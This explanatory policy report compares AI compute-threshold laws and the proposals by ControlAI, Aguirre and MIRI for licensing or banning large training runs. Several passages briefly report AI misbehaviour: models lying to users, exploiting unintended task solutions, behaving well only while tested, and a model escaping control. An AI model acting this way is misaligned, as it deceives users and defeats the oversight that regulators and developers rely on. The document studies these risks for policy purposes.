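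Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in the summer of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws substantially harmonised, which suggests that Illinois also uses 10^26 operations. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, as in New York. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, the same limit as New York's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They send these reports to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

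Illinois goes further by requiring a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, a duty that no other state had imposed (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). The audits begin in 2028. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. An audit could show that a developer had broken its promises, but the state would not necessarily learn how much compute a run had used.

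The table compares the four laws as they stand in December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute level | 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk; 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26, inferred from its similarity to the other state laws |
| Revenue test | none | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million for the audit |
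| Registration or notice | notify the Commission about each model above 10^25 within two weeks | none | company files a statement before developing or operating a frontier model | company files a statement |
| Incident reports | without undue delay, for models with systemic risk | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
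| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

### Federal orders

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, now revoked, was closer to Aguirre's register than any of the state laws are. Aguirre calls its reporting rule a slightly weaker version of his own, with a threshold of 10^26 instead of 10^25. Companies that were developing a model above the order's threshold, or intended to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, their safety test results and how they protected the weights. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. The order also required companies to report large computing clusters and their locations.

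Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme that selects models by capability instead of compute. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these benchmarks to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get it early.

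The benchmarks are secret, so a developer can't make this determination alone, as it could with a compute threshold. But the government's approach could cover a model that is dangerous despite having used little compute, such as one specialised in finding software flaws.

The administration finalised the framework for these reviews in August, though an official gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. She points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, with confidential assessment methods. She suggests the government could do the same here, with a public compute or capability threshold so that companies know whether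 they face a review, and classified tests after that. A compute threshold would then act as a first filter, as Heim recommends.

How voluntary the reviews are is also disputed. De Mooy argues that the process relies on government pressure and on companies deciding that resisting would be worse for them. In the weeks after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. The order rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing models. If companies nevertheless feel unable to refuse, the review works somewhat like a licence to release a model, but developers can still train models of any size.

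On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate White House accord. The companies again made voluntary commitments, including external audits and internal controls during training and deployment (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

### Does any law require a licence or ban large runs?

In the European Union and the United States, none of these laws or orders requires a licence to train a model, and none bans a training run because of its size. New York can penalise a company for training without a disclosure statement, but has no authority over the run once the company has filed. The Commission can restrict a model only after the provider has brought it within the Act's scope, and must base the restriction on the provider's compliance or the model's risk. A developer that follows the rules can therefore train above 10^27 FLOP, where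 ControlAI and Aguirre would ban training, and above MIRI's lower threshold of 10^24.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The most relevant bill for compute thresholds is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

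Trahan published an outline of a revised version in November that would let states keep stricter rules. She may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This is the kind of research that MIRI most wants to stop, but the rule would not prohibit it.

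Some proposals go beyond reporting. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Members of both parties have also shown interest in banning superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the new Congress will share power with a president from the other party, and the firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

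State duties could also change. Under an executive order of December 2025, a task force at the Justice Department has the job of contesting such laws, and states whose AI rules count as "onerous" lose access to part of the federal funding for broadband. If Congress or the courts removed the state rules without a federal replacement, developers in the United States would lose their only current domestic legal duties based on training compute, though the EU's duties would remain.

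## What would a licence to train require?

The licensing procedures in the three plans have not been put into practice, but in 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework for AI regulation that included licences for advanced models. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a licensing system would require developers, and the companies that support their work, to register with a government body and follow the practices it set for training and deploying models.

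Under all three plans, an authority could refuse some runs before they start, but what it would examine differs. ControlAI's regulator would examine the developer's plans for controlling risk, and MIRI's inspectors would examine the training code and data. Aguirre's regulator would examine a safety plan, but only if the developer expected to build a system with a dangerous combination of abilities.

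### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI wants to turn national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study advanced models, into independent regulators. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP would have to apply for a training licence and submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk. The plans would have to match the commitments leading companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to restrict development if the risks became unacceptable. Those commitments are voluntary, so the licence would let a regulator enforce them.

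ControlAI does not say how good a risk plan has to be. The closest its brief comes to a test is a ban on "unbounded" AI systems, meaning those without a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to train or deploy, and engineers already write them for nuclear power and aviation. According to *The AI regulator's toolbox*, the developer defines the system, identifies unacceptable outcomes and justifies its assumptions about deployment, then assesses the risks from each part of the system and from interactions between the parts. ControlAI wants the argument to show why the AI won't use the capabilities that cause concern, which requires the developer to make claims about how the model will behave, including in situations that nobody has tested.

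Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and follow know-your-customer rules, which means checking who rents their computers. A developer that tried to train a large model without a licence would then have to deceive the data centre's operator as well as the regulator. The check is weaker if the developer owns the data centre, because the same company would hold both licences.

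Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence. In ControlAI's brief for the United States, these companies would declare the purposes and sectors they intend to use the model for, and would still need any approval that a sector's regulator requires. ControlAI wants to stop a company from developing a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for only one narrow use. Only applications substantially similar to an existing licence would be approved automatically.

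In the US version, a panel of commissioners would lead the regulator. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them for staggered terms, with no more than half plus one from either party, much as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fees from the regulated companies could fund the agency, as drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration. The separate board that sets the licensing thresholds could also order the shutdown of a model or application.

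ControlAI says the regulator would monitor models during development, but doesn't specify what it would measure or how often. Under its plan, if a developer broke the prohibitions on dangerous capabilities, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. An online forum review of the full plan lists further powers, such as shutting down a training run, firing teams and, in extreme cases, dissolving the company and auctioning its assets.

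These sanctions might come too late to stop a dangerous run. A reader of *A Narrow Path* pointed out that the compute provider or developer might be slow to use a kill switch because doing so would be costly for them. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator shut them down needlessly.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a comparison of plans for stopping AI development, describes ControlAI's approach as "defense in depth". A regulator that wrongly granted a licence could still act against the model later if someone found that it had a prohibited capability.

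### Aguirre's capability tiers

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre defines the three properties that decide whether a developer needs permission:

- A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight. It also counts if someone could easily make it do so.
- It is strongly general if it can perform a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not trained for, and learn new ones.
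- It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

The number of strong properties determines the system's risk tier, from RT-0 to RT-3. RT-4 is the compute ban.

| Tier | System | Requirement before training | Requirement before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | weak in all three properties | none | none |
| RT-1 | strong in one | none | depends on the risk and the use; possibly an approved safety case |
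| RT-2 | strong in two | register with the national authority | approved safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | strong in all three | national authority approves a safety and security plan | safety case guaranteeing that the risk is below an authorised level, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to malicious use |
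| RT-4 | above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in operation | prohibited | prohibited |

Only the authority with jurisdiction over the developer needs to approve the plan before an RT-3 run. Aguirre wants deployment of an RT-2 system to require approval from national authorities wherever people can use it. Audits at this level include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, both with and without access to its internal workings.

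Aguirre's Keep the Future Human calls for licences based on safety cases and audits, with the burden of proof on developers, so a regulator could refuse a licence without proving that the system was dangerous. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would get no exemption. Their safety cases would have to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Developers of closed models would also have to assume that their models will spread, unless there was very high assurance that the models would stay secure. An open-weight developer could hardly meet the RT-3 requirement for a permanent kill switch, because users would be running copies on their own machines.

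Aguirre's scheme would also use the chips to control permission during a run. A remote governor would license a set amount of computation at a time, and could stop the run by withholding the signal for the next amount. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips, but the system could instead require signatures from several governors. Aguirre says this oversight could be limited to usage data, with no access to the model or its training data. A governor with only usage data would know how much computing a developer was doing, but not whether a half-trained model had become dangerous.

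He expects licensing to take time, since the EU AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. In the meantime he would rely on the stricter liability rules. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a judge could order a halt to training that endangered the public. Once licensing was in place, complying with it could become how developers avoid strict liability.

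### MIRI's inspectors

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the most detailed procedure of the three, although it covers only runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The government of the developer's country would report each run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international agency. The report would have to include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agency's staff could examine this material at the training site or through a secure channel, and the agency could refuse the run if its staff did not get enough access.

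Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, at the training facility. Either country's inspectors could refuse or ask for changes. They would check that the code used only techniques on a whitelist kept by the agency. Developers sometimes adjust a run after it has started, so the agency would also approve small modifications in advance, and the developer would report any it made. For some of the exempted uses, the agency could presume approval.

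During training, the agency could ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and for the final model. If monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency could pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe. The draft does not define "worrisome" and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex.

Inspectors under MIRI's proposed agreement would mostly check facts, such as whether a technique was on the list. They would not have to judge whether a model was aligned with human values, because the agreement would ban the runs that MIRI fears most. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with about 10^22 FLOP to have been innocuous so far. Models near 10^24 FLOP are much closer to the 2025 frontier, so licensing them would depend more on how well the agency could interpret a checkpoint.

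### One application under two plans

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s, the most *A Narrow Path* allows in one data centre. If the chips average half their top speed, the run will take about ten weeks and, at the price Heim assumed, cost about $30 million. Under MIRI's agreement, the company could not apply for a licence, because the run would use 30 times the compute at which the ban begins.

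Under ControlAI's plan, the company needs a training licence because the run uses three times the threshold amount of compute. It must submit its risk plans and shutdown procedures and have a safety case. The data centre also needs a compute licence, because it can perform about 10^19 FLOP/s, a hundred times the threshold for one. These requirements are the same for a translation system and an autonomous software engineer, although the safety case should be easier to make for the translation system. If another company later builds a legal research tool on the model without making it much more capable, that company gets its application licence automatically.

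Under Aguirre's plan, the company registers the run, and whoever controls the chips reports the computation done on them. The cluster also runs at ten times the speed above which it needs regular permission from a governor. If each permission covered a day's computing, the company would need about seventy permissions.

Whether the company needs approval for its safety plan depends on the model it expects to get:

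- If the model is general but below expert level and can't act on its own, it is in RT-1. The company can train without approval, but it may need a safety case before deployment.
- If the model is general and matches human experts but has little autonomy, it is in RT-2. The company registers, trains, and then has to pass audits and win approval for its safety case.
- If the model is also strongly autonomous, it is in RT-3, and the national authority must approve the safety and security plan before training.

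The company would have an incentive to predict a lower tier, and the regulator would struggle to challenge the prediction. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training. Aguirre's definition of autonomy helps a little, because a developer can't avoid RT-3 by describing its model as a chatbot if users could easily turn it into an autonomous agent.

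Aguirre's plan could also treat the same model strictly for licensing and leniently for liability. He would let lawmakers exempt runs from strict liability below a compute threshold of up to 10^26 FLOP. The run is below that maximum, so if lawmakers chose it, the company could avoid strict liability with a credible compute estimate, even for an RT-3 model. A low enough threshold would remove the exemption for this run.

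ControlAI's threshold is easier to apply in advance, since a developer can calculate its compute before training. But a developer could train a highly autonomous system with 9 × 10^24 FLOP without needing a training licence. ControlAI's regulator could act against that system only if it had one of the prohibited capabilities or lacked a safety case.

### Can a regulator judge the application?

MIRI doubts that anyone could license powerful AI competently, because people understand so little about trained models. Scher and colleagues note that training automatically sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters. Nobody can examine these and say with certainty why a model made a choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Developers' best efforts have also not stopped current models from lying to users and exploiting unintended solutions to tasks. If a developer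 doesn't understand its own model, a regulator can't independently check the most important claim in its safety case.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the regulator only has to recognise when an applicant hasn't solved the alignment problem, not solve it itself. Aguirre would put the burden of proof on the applicant, so an unconvincing case would fail. *The AI regulator's toolbox* also suggests that a red team or auditor could write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, which would help the regulator catch weak arguments. But before training, both sides would be arguing about a model that doesn't exist yet.

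A burden of proof also needs a standard, and Aguirre does not put a number on the "authorized" level of risk. Scher and colleagues say that many experts see around a 10% chance of future AI causing human extinction, and that governments routinely demand stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. A developer that accepted the 10% figure could not honestly claim that AI development as a whole meets a standard like that. It could still argue that its own run added very little to the total risk, and a regulator would struggle to disprove this.

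Drug approval is the best precedent for supporters of licensing. The FDA approves some drugs even though nobody fully understands how they work, because clinical trials measure their effects on people. Companies usually test a drug on small groups before larger ones, and the FDA reviews the results before the drug goes on sale. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls aviation and drug regulators imperfect but vital to the success of their industries, and argues that good regulation changes the direction of innovation, not the amount.

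But a drug trial endangers a limited number of people, whereas MIRI fears a failure from which humanity could not recover. Unlike a drug, a sufficiently capable model might also behave well because it is being tested, then badly afterwards. Drug regulators control human trials and sales, but a company does not normally need their approval to make a new molecule in a laboratory. The closest equivalent in AI is a licence to deploy a model, which wouldn't help if training alone could create an uncontrollable system.

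Nuclear power is a closer match on timing, since a company needs a regulator's permission before building a plant. Engineers can estimate the risk of a proposed reactor from physics and from records of how often components fail. AI developers have no comparable method, because scaling laws don't predict danger.

A regulator could rely less on prediction if it approved a run in stages, testing a checkpoint from each part before deciding whether to approve the next. MIRI's draft allows something like this, because the agency can request checkpoints and pause the run. Aguirre's governor could release computing power in instalments, but deciding when to stop would require access to the model. Staged approval would work only if dangerous abilities appeared gradually and the tests could detect them.

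Regulators could also focus on what they already know how to judge, such as information security. An auditor can assess whether a company protects its models from theft without knowing how to align them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty with rigorous oversight above a compute threshold, and *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the post announcing the proposal, mentions audits of both models and information security.

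The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that frontier AI regulation should focus on the companies that build models, and on their procedures, more than on individual models. The rules might cover a company because of its annual spending on AI research or compute. This approach would give a regulator a continuing view of the company, including experiments that never lead to a large run. But a regulator that approved of a company's general procedures might still have to decide whether to allow a particular run, and the Carnegie approach gives it less help with that decision.

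### Capture, cost and trade secrets

A licensor would also have a lot of power, and critics worry about who would end up controlling it. Established companies can afford to write long safety cases, and can lobby for conditions they already meet but newcomers would find expensive. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human is vulnerable to this because it proposes that consortia of companies, working with nonprofits and government agencies, develop the standards for safety cases. ControlAI's proposal to fund a regulator through fees has a similar weakness. Drug regulators collect fees from many companies, but only a few developers train models above 10^25 FLOP, so an AI regulator might depend on a handful of companies for its funding.

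ControlAI argues that fees would align incentives and encourage prompt decisions. It also proposes a scientific advisory group drawn from universities, to give the regulator expertise from outside the companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* objects to making the safety institute a regulator. It recommends an independent technical body that would improve evaluation methods, promote international standards and support outside assessments of models. If the two roles were separate, companies might share information more freely with the researchers, who couldn't revoke their licences.

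Governments could also capture a regulator. The forum review of ControlAI's plan considers China, where a nominally independent agency can come under pressure from the central government, local officials and industry. In one example, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported air pollution to protect local factories until the central government sent its own inspectors. An AI laboratory that brought a region money and prestige might get similar protection. The review recommends that treaty designers rely less on independence and more on competence, transparency and outside checks. It cites China's civil nuclear industry, where national regulators work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

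Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) would require developers above a "danger threshold" to obtain a review certified by a proposed multinational consortium, which could prevent a national government from simply appointing a lenient reviewer. MIRI's proposal would instead require both the United States and China to approve every monitored run. Neither government could secretly excuse its own companies, but either could block a rival's run for political reasons. A French or Indian developer would need approval from two foreign governments, and its own government might have no seat on the council that oversees the agency.

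Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the system, since it involves monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and they think perhaps one to ten people would control it. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries. Their argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect without such an agreement.

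The cost to small developers depends mostly on the licensing threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, a run costs $5 million to $10 million in computing alone, so an applicant under ControlAI's plan is already a substantial business. At MIRI's threshold of 10^22, a university laboratory might have to submit all its code and data and wait for inspectors from two countries, and the inspection could easily cost more than the run. MIRI could reduce this burden by presuming approval for more kinds of work, but each exception would make forbidden research harder for inspectors to catch. Under Aguirre's plan, a small developer would need approval to build an RT-3 system, however little compute it used.

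Trade secrets are most exposed under MIRI's procedure. Agency staff would see code and data under supervision, with a log of what they accessed, and inspectors could not take storage devices out of the facility, but an inspector could still remember a useful idea. The whitelist reduces this risk because a permitted run should contain no new algorithms, though the training data may be valuable or private. Scher and colleagues mention health records, banking data and classified material, and acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

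MIRI's researchers have published two proposals for what the agency should do with this information. In the one by Scher and colleagues, the agency shares information about declared runs with the United States and China so that each can check compliance itself. In *Article IV*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for such a treaty, the agency keeps the information confidential unless it finds a violation. Confidentiality protects companies better, but it requires both countries to trust the agency when it says a run is harmless.

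Under the other two plans, the authority would see less during training. Aguirre's governor would see only usage data, though his auditors would examine the inner workings of RT-2 models before deployment. ControlAI requires risk plans and a safety case but does not mention handing over code, so its regulator would have less evidence for checking the developer's claims.

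## What does the ban cover, and who could move the line?

Developers can't apply for a licence above the ban line, so it matters a lot which runs count as above it, what happens to existing models, and who can move the line. MIRI's draft agreement covers these questions in the most detail.

### Which runs and which models

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. They define a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and systems that learn by playing against themselves. The compute total is the higher of the operations in the number format used and their equivalent at 16-bit precision, so developers can't reduce it by switching to lower-precision numbers. The limits apply whatever the developer's purpose, and governments would have to assume that anyone exceeding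 them without authorisation from the agreement's agency is trying to build superintelligence.

The limits apply only to computation that changes a model's parameters. People could therefore still look for better prompts. They could also keep running older models, as long as inspectors could monitor any large clusters they used. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP.

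Companies have published the weights of many of these models, and nobody can recall the copies, so the draft needs a second, lower limit on post-training. Scher and colleagues accept that they can't stop people from using public models, but they think authorities could stop large modifications, which take a lot of computing. With only the main limit, a developer could repeatedly add almost 10^24 FLOP of training to an open model. The draft counts all training on a model from before the agreement as post-training, so a developer couldn't avoid the lower limit by calling the work a new run.

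Post-training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the model's total compute and eight times this limit. Under the draft, people could keep using both DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but nobody could use DeepSeek's method to turn a model like V3 into one like R1. A more efficient method might fit under the limit, and Scher and colleagues name sudden improvements in fine-tuning as a major risk to the agreement.

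Article IV limits each run but has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could therefore split a large modification into pieces smaller than 10^22 FLOP and not have to declare any of them. Negotiators could close this gap by counting all the compute behind a model, as Aguirre does.

Because existing models would stay in use, the ban's effect also depends on when it starts. Developers would have a reason to finish their largest runs before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AIs of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through ordinary use. They warned that if someone trains a dangerous model before the ban starts, governments will have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures.

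That warning has become more pressing with Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from wide release because it can carry out cyberattacks. In Persuasion in June 2026, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti quoted the head of the National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If MIRI's agreement took effect now, its training limits would not stop Anthropic from running Mythos.

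The other two plans give existing models less protection. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* caps the total compute behind any model's output at 10^27 FLOP. Read literally, this forbids running a model above the cap as well as training one, so it would cover models finished before the law passed. No model above the cap existed when he wrote. ControlAI's prohibitions depend on what a model can do, so they could also apply to existing models.

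### Exemptions for particular uses

The Coalition Technical Body, the agency in MIRI's draft, could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. Exempt runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP under the agency's supervision, and the draft sets no upper limit. Exempt runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could get a presumption of approval. The United States or China could veto any exemption.

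These exemptions exist because compute doesn't reliably distinguish narrow systems from general ones. A driving system trained on years of video could use as much compute as a chatbot without coming any closer to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to keep such work legal, and would also permit research on drug discovery, climate modelling and similar applications.

Deciding which systems count as narrow requires some of the judgement that a compute line was meant to avoid. A system that looks for tumours in scans is easy to classify. A medical assistant that reads patients' records, answers their questions and reasons about unfamiliar symptoms is much harder, because a developer would probably build it on a general language model. The director-general would have to decide whether that model was safe, and MIRI doubts that any licensing authority could do this competently. The vetoes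 are a safeguard, but they also let one country block another's medical research.

### How long the bans last

MIRI's agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting it open, but suggest several:

- alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
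- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious, globally monitored project is in place to do the development.

Governments might also want to wait for solutions to problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They prefer an agreement that allows a long halt, which leaders could later shorten.

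A country could still leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a phrase that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond what they readily find in past treaties. A treaty without an end date can also collapse. The United States withdrew in 2019 from its 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian non-compliance, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer follow the treaty.

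ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. During that time, countries would first build international institutions that could survive geopolitical rivalry, then work on the science needed for powerful AI under human control, including reliable ways to measure intelligence. The 20 years are a target for how long the measures should work, and ControlAI's summary of the plan does not say that the ban would lapse afterwards.

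Miotti warns in Persuasion that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become small enough to make monitoring impossible. If he is right, a ban at 10^27 FLOP would no longer prevent superintelligence well before the 20 years were over, unless someone lowered the threshold.

Aguirre gives no end date and no test for lifting his caps. He thinks people might eventually choose to build a form of AGI that they can control, or even decide that machines would run the world better. He asks that they make such choices with deep scientific understanding and after a worldwide discussion, instead of leaving them to companies racing each other.

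MIRI's conditions are more specific than Aguirre's, but they would be hard to meet in practice because researchers would need to show that alignment methods work on systems far more capable than the ones they are allowed to train. They could study existing frontier models, and the exemption for safety evaluations might permit some larger runs, but neither would tell them much about superintelligence.

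### Should one laboratory go beyond the line?

One response to this problem is to let a single international laboratory continue. In 2023 Miotti co-wrote a proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would pay for it, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still build narrow AI.

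The main argument for such a laboratory is that, with no rivals, it could take as long as it needed to investigate a worrying result, whereas a company that stopped to do so would risk losing its lead. It could also be more secure than several competing companies, and governments would have a reason to support the ban because they would share in whatever the laboratory produced. Miotti and his co-authors did not address whether governments would agree to the moratorium.

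The compute-cap treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted the same year does not mention MAGIC. In an online discussion of the treaty, one reader noted this and argued that an exemption would be a very bad idea. The reader wrote that the reason for a cap is that nobody, whether a company, an army or an international organisation, knows how to build AGI safely, and that it makes no difference who built an AI that escapes control.

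The reader also argued that if the line is low enough that crossing it is surely safe, countries will want to cross it for their own critical projects. If it is so high that nobody can be sure, then it isn't safe for MAGIC to cross it either. The reader thought the public could accept a rule with no exceptions, but would not accept being told that something is too dangerous for them but fine for a more responsible group.

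This argument works well against a laboratory meant to build AGI, but less well against one allowed to go slightly further than everyone else. MIRI deliberately puts its line below the level it considers dangerous, so some runs above the line are probably safe, and a careful laboratory could learn from them. But supporters of such a laboratory would still have to explain how it would know when to stop.

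*A Narrow Path* seems to include the kind of single international body that Aguirre mentions. Readers of ControlAI's announcement discuss a body called GUARD, and one compares the plan to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. That reader suggests that letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions might make the industry more willing to accept it. The plan's executive summary gives no compute limit for an international laboratory.

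MIRI makes a globally monitored project one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions, so the project would come after the halt. Aguirre does not propose an exempt laboratory.

### Who can change the number

A fixed compute threshold can become too high or too low. Better algorithms make the permitted runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it, while evidence that larger models are safe would be a reason to raise it.

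Under MIRI's draft, the director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists only of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. The same emergency power covers the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster, which Scher and colleagues suggest might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. The draft doesn't specify whether the director-general could issue the same emergency change again when the 30 days end.

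The agency would get its evidence by testing models trained within the limits, to learn what a given amount of compute could produce. It could also examine their training data, for instance to check that nobody was training a model to automate AI research. The tests would help it decide whether to lower the line, but would provide little evidence about whether it could safely raise the line, because almost all the new models it tested would be below it.

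Suppose researchers discover a way to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute. The director-general lowers the ban line from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that day. A month later, one of the two countries refuses to confirm the change, and the line returns to 10^24. A run of that size using the discovery would be as capable as an older run of 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's whitelist should keep the new method out of monitored runs, but a developer working in secret would not follow it.

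Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it makes tightening them just as hard. A fixed threshold becomes more permissive every year as algorithms improve, so a deadlock between Washington and Beijing would in effect loosen the limits.

Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them, and any amendment it agreed to would take effect for everyone. All members could attend a review conference every three years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold between conferences, so the agency could not rely on these conferences to keep the thresholds up to date.

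*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Its 15-country Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten countries elected for two-year terms. The director-general has the same 30-day power, but the council can make a change permanent by majority vote if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours, and no country has a veto.

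Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could move the line over the objections of both the United States and China. Neither country could then block a stricter limit, but that might also make them less likely to join. Exemptions are harder to get, since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a two-thirds majority for each. If the director-general proposed it, the council could raise the line for everybody with fewer votes than it would need to exempt one medical project.

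The remaining proposals have less developed procedures:

- In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, countries promise to negotiate in good faith over a new international organisation, which would update the thresholds.
- ControlAI would leave its licensing thresholds to the AI Safety Board.
- Aguirre's caps are "adjustable as appropriate" by the governments that host AI systems. He also wants an international agreement, but doesn't specify a vote or a body for changing the numbers.

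The forum proposal that counts the whole graph of computations behind a model has separate rules for raising and lowering its thresholds. The thresholds rise slightly every day on a published schedule, which avoids a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. A neutral international board of experts can lower them by rapid vote when someone discovers a more efficient way to use compute. This deals with the deadlock in MIRI's draft, but it relies on a slow rise being safe, which is the assumption MIRI is least willing to make.

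The EU has a procedure in force for changing its own 10^25 threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. An emergency change under MIRI's draft, by contrast, needs active support to stay in force. The EU also has less at stake, because its threshold triggers duties such as testing and reporting, not a ban.

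### What the arms-control precedents support

Scher and colleagues cite past treaties to argue that governments could accept a numerical ban. They caution that precedent shows countries can put a mechanism into practice, but not that it will work for AI.

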